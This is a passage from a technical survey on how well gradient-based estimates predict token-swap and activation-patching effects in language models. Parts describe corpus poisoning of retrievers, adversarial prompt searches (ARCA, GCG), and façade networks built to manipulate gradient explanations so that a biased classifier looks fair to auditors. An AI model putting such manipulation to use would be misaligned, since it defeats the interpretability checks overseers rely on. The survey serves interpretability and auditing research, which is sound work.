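where $\xi$ is some point on that line. The last term is the error of the estimate. We can also write it as $\tfrac12\kappa\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, half the curvature along the displacement times its squared length. The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\xi$ exists but doesn't give its location.

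For the swap from "good" to "fine" in the toy model, the estimate is −0.071 and the true change is −0.202, so the error is −0.132. The displacement has length 1, so the curvature at $\xi$ must be twice the error, or −0.264. The curvature is only −0.136 at "good" and reaches −0.264 about 37% of the way to "fine", where the score has begun to steepen.

If the curvature is constant, doubling the displacement doubles the estimate but quadruples the error. So a model's response can be almost perfectly linear for a push of 0.001 but not for a token swap. Replacing the unknown curvature with the largest value it takes anywhere gives an upper limit on the error, but this limit is often too loose to use. In the toy model, the limit is 7.7 for the swap from "good" to "bad", although no two scores differ by more than 2.

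### Size, sign and order

An estimate used to report how much a word contributed to a prediction needs to be about the right size, but one used to decide whether an edit would raise or lower the score only needs the right sign. The sign is certain to be right if the error is smaller in magnitude than the estimate, and it can be right by luck if the error is larger. For the swap from "good" to "film", the error is nearly six times the estimate, but the estimate and the actual change are both negative.

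A search for the best replacement only needs the estimates to rank candidates correctly near the top of the list. An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change the order. Two candidates are ranked in the wrong order only if their errors differ by more than their estimates do. The toy model's estimates rank the top candidates correctly, but those of the version with $e_2^2 - 0.25$ subtracted do not.

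### Measurements on token swaps

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared how token swaps rank by the first-order estimate with how they rank by true effect. They used a dense retriever, a model that turns search queries and passages into vectors and ranks the passages by their dot products with the query. The token with the best estimate was truly the best choice 9% of the time. The most natural reading of their wording is that this token was among the ten truly best choices 58% of the time, but it could also mean that the truly best token was among the ten with the best estimates 58% of the time.

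A method that finds the best token 9% of the time is unreliable for choosing a single edit, but far better than chance. In a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size in an example from Su and colleagues, a random token would be the best one 0.003% of the time and among the ten best 0.03% of the time. These results fit the usual practice of running the model on a shortlist of candidate tokens.

Prompt searches for language models depend on the same ordering. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate features inside a language model, calls this the "operative assumption" of one such search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The sizes of the estimates are probably much less reliable than their order, which would explain why Du and colleagues' sampler rejected nearly every proposal based on raw estimates.

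### Averaging gradients from several tokens

The estimate normally uses the gradient at the token that is already in the text. That token has no special importance if the replacement could come from anywhere in the vocabulary. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore average over several tokens. Their algorithm, ARCA, looks for unwanted behaviour, such as a harmless prompt that GPT-2 completes with an insult, by changing one token at a time. At each position it tries $k$ random tokens, computes the gradient $g_j$ at each of them, and ranks every candidate $w$ by

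$$E_w\cdot\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_j .$$

It then computes the exact score for the top-ranked candidates. The $k$ gradients fit into one batch, so they add only a modest amount of computation.

Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps for two reasons. An average varies less than a single gradient, and it should fit the score better across the whole vocabulary, since first-order estimates get worse with distance. They found that averaging worked better than using the current token, but this doesn't show which reason was responsible.

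In the toy model, the slopes at "good", "fine", "film" and "bad" are 0.071, 0.420, 1 and 0.071, so both coordinates of the gradient averaged over all four tokens are 0.390.

| Swap from "good" to | True change | Estimate from the gradient at "good" | Estimate from the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | −0.202 | −0.071 | −0.390 |
| film | −0.964 | −0.141 | −0.781 |
| bad | −1.928 | −0.283 | −1.561 |

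The average gives a much better estimate for the two distant tokens and a slightly worse one for the near token. It also removes the distortion in the altered toy model. Subtracting $e_2^2 - 0.25$ lowers the second coordinate of the gradient by 1 at "good" and "fine" and raises it by 1 at "film" and "bad", so the average stays the same. These changes cancel exactly only because there are two tokens on each side. Averaging over a few random tokens from a real vocabulary would remove only part of such a distortion.

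ARCA also deals with an error unrelated to distance. It changes tokens in the model's output as well as in the prompt, and its score includes the log-probability of the output. Replacing an output token changes which token's probability counts towards the score, but the embedding gradient reflects only the token's influence on later tokens. No tokens follow the last output token, so the gradient of the log-probability at its embedding is zero whatever the candidates are. Jones and colleagues calculate the missing part exactly from one forward pass, which gives the probability of every token at that position.

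When the replacement token is known, the best place to take a single gradient is often halfway to it. Let $h(t)$ be the score at a fraction $t$ of the way from the old token to the new one. The expansions of $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ around the midpoint have the same second-order term, $\tfrac18h''(\tfrac12)$, which cancels when we subtract them, so estimating the change in score by $h'(\tfrac12)$ leaves only a third-order error. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use such midpoint gradients in *Whose Effect Is It?* to analyse the effect of copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another.

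For the toy model, the midpoint estimates are −0.181 for "fine" and −0.840 for "film", both close to the true values. But for "bad" the midpoint is the zero vector, where tanh is steepest, and the estimate is −4, while the true value is −1.928. So a third-order error can still be large when the displacement is long. The method also needs a new gradient for every swap, which takes more computation than running the edited text.

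### How the error grows along the way

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) measures how linear estimates become less accurate with distance. Garg and Beck damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences, without changing the right answer. The models recovered on some prompts and failed on others.

They tested the estimate on hidden states, not input embeddings. At a chosen layer, they took the vector at the final position, from which the model predicts the next token, for both the clean and the damaged prompt. They added a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the two vectors to the clean one, ran the remaining layers, and compared the change in a logit with the first-order estimate.

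At a quarter of the displacement, the estimates closely matched the true changes for both groups of prompts. At the full displacement, the errors were much larger for prompts on which the model failed. In pretrained models, the ratio between the two groups' errors rose from about 2 at a quarter of the displacement to about 4 at the full one. Garg and Beck also report a ratio of 6 to 8 at the final layer. In their conclusion, they attribute this figure to small attention-only models that they trained on number sequences, though the body of the paper doesn't clearly separate the two settings.

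They argue that the rising ratio is a sign of curvature, and that larger displacements alone would give a constant ratio. This argument is weaker than it seems, because purely quadratic errors would grow with $\alpha^2$ in both groups and also give a constant ratio. A rising ratio suggests third-order or higher terms, and larger displacements could make those terms significant too.

Better evidence comes from their fits of the error against what they call the residual norm, presumably the length of the displacement. In four pretrained models, the slope was 3 to 9 times as steep for failures as for recoveries. In Llama-3-8B, for example, it was 0.221 for failures and 0.051 for recoveries. The absolute errors were largest for the damage that mattered most, but they may not be larger relative to the true change, because the output probably changed more on the prompts that failed.

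Curvature also depends on training. When Garg and Beck further trained one of their small models on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, its linearisation error per unit of displacement fell. The model could then get half its answers right with 90% of the numbers corrupted, up from 40% before the extra training.

The effect of a different change to hidden states was closer to linear. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), researchers scaled down the hidden state of one token at one layer while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct worked through mathematics problems. The median drop in the answer's log-likelihood stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction. They measured this on eight problems, among the quarter of cases with the largest effects. Scaling a vector down doesn't move it towards another token's vector, and a median close to the prediction can hide large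 errors in individual cases.

### Where attention bends

A transformer has curvature wherever it does something other than add vectors or multiply them by fixed matrices. One important source is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values.

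If only one key changes, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The weight on that key is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} ,$$

where $z$ measures how well the key matches the query compared with all the other keys. The slope of this curve is $a(1-a)$, which is almost zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose $z$ is 6, so the head puts a weight of 0.9975 on one token. The slope is 0.00247. If another token whose key matches poorly replaces it, and $z$ falls to −2, the linear estimate of the change in weight is −8 × 0.00247 = −0.020. The weight actually drops to 0.119, a change of −0.878, 44 times as large. For the reverse swap, the slope at $z = -2$ is 0.105, so the estimate is 8 × 0.105 = 0.840, within 5% of the true change.

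The gradient therefore fails here for a token that the head attends to almost exclusively. Part of the embedding gradient remains, because a swap also changes the token's value, and the head passes on 99.75% of a small change in that value. But the estimate leaves out the possibility that the head may stop attending to the position once the new token is there.

Kramár and colleagues studied this in attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation with its value from another prompt. For keys and queries, their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. If the score has a derivative of 2 with respect to the attention weight in the example, the ordinary estimate is −0.04 and the corrected one is −1.76. Correcting the estimates for all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward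 passes. In Pythia-12B, ordinary attribution patching ranked many keys and queries low despite their large true effects, and the correction fixed most of these mistakes.

The repair would be harder to use for screening token swaps. Attribution patching gets the new keys and queries by running the second prompt. In a search over a whole vocabulary, each candidate gives a different second prompt, and the keys in the deeper layers are unknown until one runs that prompt.

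They also found that the estimate can fail with only a little curvature. An activation can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, it is −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the effects don't cancel in every estimate. It takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

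### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and rescales the result to a standard size. Lengthening the centred vector does not change the output, so the derivative in that vector's direction is zero.

Suppose the toy model rescaled each embedding to length 1 before adding up its coordinates. "Good" would score 0.852 and "bad" would score −0.852. Changing an embedding's length would not change its score, so the derivative along the embedding's own direction would be zero. The embeddings of "good" and "bad" point in opposite directions, so the swap follows that same line. The linear estimate would be exactly 0, while the true change would be −1.705. Gradient times input would also be 0 for every token. The effect is weaker in a real transformer, which adds each layer's output to a running vector, the residual stream, without normalising that vector.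 An embedding's length relative to those outputs therefore still matters.

This is a convincing reason to expect errors, but one direct test found no sign that it was the main cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares attribution patching with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, with and without layer normalisation. The test used the residual stream before each block, where the estimates are known to be especially poor. The researchers were surprised to find that the estimates were no more accurate without layer normalisation. The rest of the network evidently has enough curvature to cause errors of a similar size, at least in this small model.

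### Estimated and exact patching

The most extensive measurements of the linear estimate's accuracy come from attribution patching, because researchers can check each estimate by replacing the activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) checked the estimates for connections between components of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

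The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues conclude that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be, but the slope alone doesn't show this. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. We would therefore expect a slope of about 0.53 if the estimates and the true effects were about equally spread out but often disagreed. For a few outliers, though, Syed and colleagues traced the score along the path between the two activations and found that it rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so those estimates were too large.

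Despite these errors, their method was better on two of three tasks than a slower method based on exact patching at finding the connections earlier researchers had identified as important. A method can separate important connections from unimportant ones even when its estimates of each connection's effect are poor.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series. For an activation $a$ and a replacement $a + \delta$, their estimate is

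$$g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta ,$$

with the Hessian $H$ taken at $a$. There is no need to compute the whole Hessian. Differentiating the number $g\cdot\delta$ once more gives the vector $H\delta$, and its dot product with $\delta$ gives the correction.

In the toy model, this changes the estimate for "good" to "fine" from −0.071 to −0.139, and for "good" to "bad" from −0.283 to −1.373. Both new estimates are closer to the true values of −0.202 and −1.928. It does not change the overestimate for "film" to "good", because tanh has zero curvature at zero.

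They tested attention heads and other components in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to identify the right person in a sentence, and the second prompt changes a name. In the other two tasks, recalling a fact and choosing a larger number, the second prompt has a random token in place of one of the originals. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error when the displacement is divided into five steps and the correction is applied at each.

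| Model and task | First-order error, % | With curvature, one step, % | With curvature, five steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction usually helps, but for names in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the displacement was too long for the curvature at the starting point to predict the rest of the path well.

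The errors on facts are harder to explain. Adding up enough small steps must give the exact effect of replacing one activation, but five steps barely reduced these errors. Integrated gradients with ten steps left errors of almost the same size, 40.6% and 63.9%. The cause could be very sharp bends that both methods stepped over, or some mismatch between the estimated and measured effects.

In these tests too, the estimates could order effects well while getting their sizes wrong. Zhang and Wang report rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) between the estimated and true effects of 0.35 for Pythia-410M and up to 0.72 for facts in Gemma-2-2B. If there are no ties, these correspond to about 68% and 86% of pairs in the right order. The 0.72 came from a task on which the sizes were off by half the range. Individual components can still be ranked far from their true position. One attention head in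 GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Most of the curvature seems to arise in the layers after the replaced activation. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%. This local curvature was 2 to 66 times smaller than the curvature of the whole network and almost uncorrelated with it. The result is compatible with Kramár and colleagues' fix, which deals with keys and queries that feed directly into a softmax.

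A correction that is large relative to the first-order estimate can be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. In the toy model, the ratio is 0.96 for the swap from "good" to "fine", which correctly signals a poor estimate. For the swap from "film" to "good", the ratio is 0, although the estimate is twice the true change.

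The correction also takes more compute than finding the exact answer. Correcting the estimate for one component takes one forward and two backward passes, while replacing the component's activation and running the model gives the exact answer in one forward pass. The same is true of token swaps. A single gradient gives linear estimates for the whole vocabulary, but each candidate token has its own $\delta$ and needs its own correction.

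### Learning from a few exact measurements

If exact measurements take relatively little compute, they can also be used to correct the unchecked estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that within one prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method exactly measures a small sample of components with both large and small estimates, then adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the remaining exact measurements to check the components with the largest estimates.

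With 256 exact measurements per layer of up to 14,336 neurons, this correction lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same time to check only the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

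A second version learns the average error of each attention head from earlier prompts of the same kind. On factual prompts, it cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But it raised the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B and had no clear benefit on a test of grammatical agreement. Where it did help, the researchers project that it would have to be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements took.

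One could try the single-prompt version on token swaps by running a random sample of edited texts and shifting all the other estimates by the median error. This might make their sizes more accurate and correct the signs of some small estimates. It wouldn't help one choose between the swaps one hasn't run, because adding the same number to all their estimates doesn't change their order.

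## Whether points between tokens say anything about text

First-order estimates can fail because the score curves between two tokens. A sceptic can go further and argue that the gradient needn't have any connection with text, even at the token where one computes it. Adding $e_2^2 - 0.25$ to the toy model's score left every token's score unchanged only because of a coincidence in the embeddings, but for any smooth score and any vocabulary, one can add a similar term that changes the gradient at a token without changing any token's score.

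### Same outputs, any gradients

Suppose no two tokens have the same embedding, and let $r$ be half the smallest distance between two embeddings. Let $b(u)$ be a bump, a smooth function that equals 1 at $u = 0$ and 0 wherever $\lVert u\rVert \ge r$. One example is $\exp\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{1-\lVert u\rVert^2/r^2}\big)$ for $\lVert u\rVert < r$. Now choose a vector $a_w$ for each token and define a new score

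$$\tilde s(e) = s(e) + \sum_w b(e - E_w)\; a_w\cdot(e - E_w).$$

At the embedding of token $v$, the term for $v$ is zero because $e - E_v$ is zero. All the other terms are zero because their bumps don't reach that far. So $\tilde s(E_v) = s(E_v)$, and every token keeps its score. By the product rule, however, the term for $v$ has the gradient $b(0)\,a_v = a_v$ at that point, which gives

$$\nabla\tilde s(E_v) = \nabla s(E_v) + a_v .$$

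Since we can choose $a_v$ freely, we can give each token any gradient. The argument extends to whole texts of a given length if we join the embeddings of each text into one long vector and put a bump around each of the finitely many texts.

In the toy model the smallest distance is 1, so $r$ is 0.5. With $a$ = (−1.0707, −1.0707) at "good", the gradient there becomes (−1, −1). The estimated effects of replacing "good" with "fine", "film" and "bad" are +1, +2 and +4, while the true effects are still −0.202, −0.964 and −1.928. The estimates have the wrong signs and rank the swaps in reverse order.

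A model's behaviour on text therefore doesn't determine its gradients. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a related result for data on a $d$-dimensional surface in $D$-dimensional space. For any classifier, there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the surface but whose gradient matches a chosen target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, once the gradient and target are suitably scaled. They explain that this is possible because training determines the classifier only along the surface.

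In one of their examples, a bank's loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4 times income minus tax is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times that difference to the score without changing any decision. The weights are then 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender seems hardly to matter.

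Texts are isolated points, which have dimension zero, so the bound $d/D$ is zero and the match can be exact. As a remedy, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data. This doesn't help with text, because no direction runs along an isolated point.

### A façade over a real model

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, manipulated the gradients of real text classifiers. They took a trained model based on BERT and added the outputs of a smaller network, which they call a façade:

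$$\tilde f = f_{\text{orig}} + g .$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If the façade $g$ gives all labels nearly the same score on every text but has steep slopes at the token embeddings, the original model decides the predictions while the façade dominates the gradients. Wang and colleagues trained the façade to minimise

$$-\lambda\sum_{j\in A} a_j - \mathbb{H}(g),$$

where $a_j$ is token $j$'s share of the text's total gradient times input, in absolute values, and $A$ is the set of positions that should look important. $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the façade's predictions, which is highest when they are uniform. One façade made the first word look important, and another did the same for stop words, very common words such as "the".

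Simply adding the two networks' outputs would be easy to spot, so they also merged them layer by layer. Each merged weight matrix has the original's weights in one block, the façade's in another and zeros elsewhere, which keeps the two computations separate until the end. The merged model is the same size as the larger standard version of BERT and runs on the same code.

The merged models made the same prediction as the original on 99% of examples in a sentiment task and 98% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But the share of sentiment examples in which the first word had the largest gradient times input rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. Another classifier, trained on biographies of surgeons and physicians, was heavily biased by gender. Gender pronouns got 15% more attribution than the average token in the original classifier, and 56% less after it was merged with the stop-word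 façade.

The first-word façade hindered HotFlip less. Against the original sentiment model, one swap changed the prediction for 31.7% of examples. Against the merged model, a similar share, 31.4%, needed two swaps, because HotFlip usually used its first swap on the first word. The stop-word façade was much more effective, because HotFlip tried to replace all the stop words before reaching the words that mattered.

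Integrated gradients hardly changed: the first word ranked highest in 2.8% of sentiment examples, compared with 2.2% before. This is probably because the façade's output is nearly constant, so its gradients mostly cancel along the path from the baseline. But the figure rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the original model to have small gradients.

### Ordinary models between tokens

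Wang and colleagues call their experiment a worst-case "stress test", and it required a network trained for the purpose. Ordinary training does not reward steep slopes that leave the outputs unchanged. The gradients of ordinary models also carry some information about swaps. In the retriever that Su, Nakov and Cardie tested, gradients identified the best swap far more often than chance, which would be very unlikely if the slopes at tokens were arbitrary.

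Marro and colleagues tested how six models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families respond to embeddings between tokens. They replaced a word in a prompt with a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and gradually shifted it from the first to the second. When they asked whether the blend was red, the answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked Llama 3 whether it was a fruit, the answer stayed "yes" throughout.

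When the models were given a prompt about the blend's most common colour, the top prediction in Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 was "green" for part of the way, rather than the red of apples or the yellow of bananas. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between the two with a colour of its own.

A simpler explanation is that "green" is the second choice for both fruits, since apples and unripe bananas can both be green. Suppose a model gives red, green and yellow probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for apples, and 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 for bananas. If all the logits change in a straight line between the two tokens, the probabilities halfway are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which makes "green" the most likely answer. A new answer between two tokens is therefore compatible with exactly linear logits and doesn't require a new concept.

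In their measurements on 50 pairs of objects, the transitions were smooth but far from straight. They asked yes-or-no questions about each pair and divided the steepest slope along the way by the total range of the output. A straight line would give 1, and the average was 6.2. At that slope, the output would cross its whole range in about a sixth of the distance. In about 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" also went at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two ends.

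Other evidence suggests that models treat many blends almost like the token with the larger share. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied soft thinking, in which a model reasons by feeding back an average of token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities, instead of choosing one token. Over nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning, the next prediction was usually almost identical to the prediction from the most probable token alone. Many of those blends may have consisted almost entirely of one token, but the paper also tested blends of 60% of one token and 40% of another with a different continuation. Traces of both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, and then the 40% token's continuation faded while the other became dominant.

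If a model's output hardly changes over the first 40% of the way from one token to another, the gradient at the first token will badly underestimate the effect of replacing it with the second. So even if a network is orderly between tokens and its behaviour there is closely related to its behaviour on text, its gradients can still be poor estimates of the sizes of swap effects.

### Letting a token fade out

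Marro and colleagues also found a way to move continuously between texts of different lengths. They give each token a duration $d_k$, which is 1 for an ordinary token. If $z_k$ measures how well token $k$ matches an attention head's query, the head's weight on that token becomes

$$a_k = \frac{d_k\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j d_j\,e^{z_j}} .$$

If an attention head would divide its attention equally between two tokens, giving one of them a duration of 0.5 lowers its weight from 1/2 to 1/3. Durations also set positions. Each token starts where the previous one ends, so shortening a token moves everything after it closer to what came before.

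As a token's duration approaches 0, attention to it disappears and the later tokens move up, so the limit is the text with that token deleted. Both ends of this path are real texts, unlike those of a path to the zero vector. The derivative with respect to duration would also give a first-order estimate of the effect of deleting the token, including the shift in positions, which the swap formula and Liaw and colleagues' masking weights both leave out. Marro and colleagues do not test such estimates.

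They gave Llama 3 a sentence consisting of the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they shortened all four tokens, its answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. On 200 counting tasks, the six models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as a model that ignored duration would. Leaving out numbers larger than the true count lowers this ratio to 2.7. When the models counted the steps in how-to tutorials, the ratio without those larger numbers was 3.05. On the word-counting tasks, Llama 3 produced 89% of the expected numbers at some duration, while Gemma 1 produced 35%.

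The formula helps explain the counting. Four copies of "apple" with a duration of 0.5 get the same total attention weight as two ordinary copies and take up the same space. The altered input closely resembles a real text with two apples, so "2" is a reasonable output.

An experiment with sums fits this explanation. When Marro and colleagues shortened one of two numbers to be added, most models began to treat it as a single digit. For 24 + 13, for example, the first digit of the answer changed from 3 to 2. This happened in 87% to 100% of cases for five of the models, but in only 26% for Llama 3, which reads a two-digit number as one token. Halving a pair of digit tokens gives something like a one-digit number, while half of a single token for "13" doesn't resemble any shorter number. Points between texts seem to be most informative when they resemble another text.

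### Rounding to the nearest token

Another way to test the space between tokens is to search it for useful vectors and then try to turn them into text. Prompt tuning freezes a model's weights and uses gradients to adjust a series of vectors placed before the input until the model does some task well. These vectors, often called a soft prompt, don't have to be token embeddings.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether the tokens nearest to such vectors describe what the vectors do. They tuned prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from the embeddings of a text they had picked in advance. The 62 texts they used were instructions for unrelated tasks or random sentences. On four of the tasks, the tokens nearest to the tuned vectors still had a word overlap of at least 94% with the chosen text, and accuracy was at most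 2% lower than without the penalty.

With one prompt, for example, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest tokens were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, it rated film reviews, although the nearest tokens were a line of computer code. Vectors tied to a true description of the task did no better than vectors tied to irrelevant text. The penalty reduced accuracy on one task by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model and by 0.2% in the largest, so the mismatch was easier to produce in larger models.

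Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many vectors round to the same token, and that a deep network can respond very differently to different vectors among them. A 14-token prompt for the version of GPT-2 they mainly used has almost 18,000 adjustable numbers. Unlike Wang and colleagues' façade, this experiment didn't change the model's weights, so unmodified models also have behaviours close to a text's embeddings that the text itself doesn't produce. But finding them took a deliberate search, and most small changes to the embeddings may have no such effect.

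*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites this work for the finding that rounding a well-trained soft prompt "strongly degrades performance". Rounding a soft prompt to an irrelevant instruction leaves only that instruction and loses whatever the tuning had added.

*EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the embeddings of "please reason step by step", with a request to mark the final answer, and used gradients to adjust them. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of mathematics problems from 14.74% to 58.96%. Yet the closest token to each adjusted vector, measured by dot product, was still the original one, so rounding the vectors to tokens would give back the original prompt and lose the entire improvement.

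Hou and colleagues take the closeness as a sign that the prompt kept its meaning. Closeness alone can't establish this, because Khashabi and colleagues found that vectors near an instruction can make a model do something else. But Hou and colleagues may be right in this case, because the adjusted vectors may mostly have stopped a malfunction. Before the adjustment, more than two-thirds of the model's failed solutions ended in a loop that repeated the same phrase, and afterwards such loops nearly disappeared.

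Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by computing gradients only at real tokens. Their method keeps a set of continuous vectors. At each step, it rounds them to tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens and uses it to update the continuous vectors. In one test, they searched for prompts that matched an image according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and gave the prompts to an image generator with the same text encoder. On one dataset, the new images had an average similarity to the originals of 0.697 with eight-token text prompts and 0.408 with soft prompts of the same length. The soft prompts apparently relied on features of the vector space that mattered for CLIP's score but not for the generator.

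### Models that train on blends

The sceptical argument assumes that a model only has to behave correctly on text. Some recent models also train on blends of tokens, so a bump that changed their outputs on those blends would usually affect the training loss.

Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, train models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They first run the model on the correct text to get its predicted distribution $p$ for each token of the solution. Then they replace the one-hot vector $x$ of the correct token with

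$$(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p ,$$

and train the model to predict the next token from the resulting embeddings. The entries of this vector still add up to 1, so every input is a weighted average of token embeddings. They draw $\alpha$ at random from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, which puts it below 0.1 about 40% of the time. The model therefore often trains on points very close to real tokens.

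Training with these blends raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points in seven models. Gemma2-2B scored 44.7% with ordinary training, 45.6% with the best level of random noise, and 48.5% with blends. The gain evidently came from moving towards plausible alternatives, because moving in random directions helped much less.

The same weights determine a model's output on text and on blends, so training on one can improve the other. This is evidence that the space between tokens is relevant to text. But the training constrains the slopes in few directions. At each position, the blends lie on a single line from the correct token towards the average of the model's own predictions, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Slopes towards implausible tokens, which an attacker might want to insert, remain largely unconstrained. Fahes and colleagues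 measured accuracy on problems and did not check whether gradients became better at predicting swaps.

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama and Qwen models that reason in blends with added noise. With one attempt per problem, these models did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens. With 32 attempts, they were more likely to find a right answer at least once. The best results came from training on blends and then running the models on ordinary tokens. Fahes and colleagues similarly found that their trained Gemma2-2B model scored 48.5% with ordinary tokens but 43.3% when it reasoned in blends. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures mainly in training and ordinary tokens afterwards. These models take blends as real inputs during training, but they still process text best.

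In diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several steps, blends can also be inputs in normal use. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model that feeds back weighted sums of embeddings to preserve information about tokens it hasn't finalized. The paper notes that simply adding these sums to the input embeddings makes training unstable.

The meaning of a blend also depends on how the model was trained. In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) speed up the first phase of training by averaging the embeddings of several neighbouring tokens into one vector. They trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1.68 trillion tokens this way, with 16 tokens per vector, before switching to ordinary text. It reached a slightly lower loss than a conventionally trained model in about 40% of the computing time.

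In the toy model, the average of "good" and "film" is (1, 0). In the first phase of Peng and colleagues' training, that vector would stand for the phrase "good film" without its word order. In Fahes and colleagues' training, it would stand for a position that could hold either word. A gradient computed at "good" in the direction of "film" would therefore describe the start of adding "film" in the first model and of replacing "good" with "film" in the second.

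## Whether integration or curvature repairs saturation in language models

The gradient at a token that matters can be small because the score has flattened out there. To correct for this, integrated gradients averages gradients along a path to the text, and second-order methods add the curvature at the text. Both take extra computation, which is wasted if language models rarely saturate at ordinary inputs. Whether they do depends partly on the choice of score.

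### Flatness from the output

The softmax is nearly flat where a model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. If a model has two possible outputs and gives the first a probability of 0.99, the first logit is about 4.6 higher than the second. A token swap that lowers this gap by 5 cuts the probability to 0.40, a drop of 0.59, but the first-order estimate of the drop is 5 × 0.0099, or about 0.05.

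This flatness disappears if one instead differentiates the gap between the logits of two possible next tokens, which equals the gap between their log-probabilities. The log-probability of a single token is still nearly flat when the model is confident, because its slope is $1-p$, which is 0.01 here.

At a single text, the choice between probability and log-probability doesn't affect how the input tokens rank. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, write out the gradient of a softmax output, which one can rearrange as

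$$\nabla p_t = p_t\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_i p_i \nabla z_i\Big),$$

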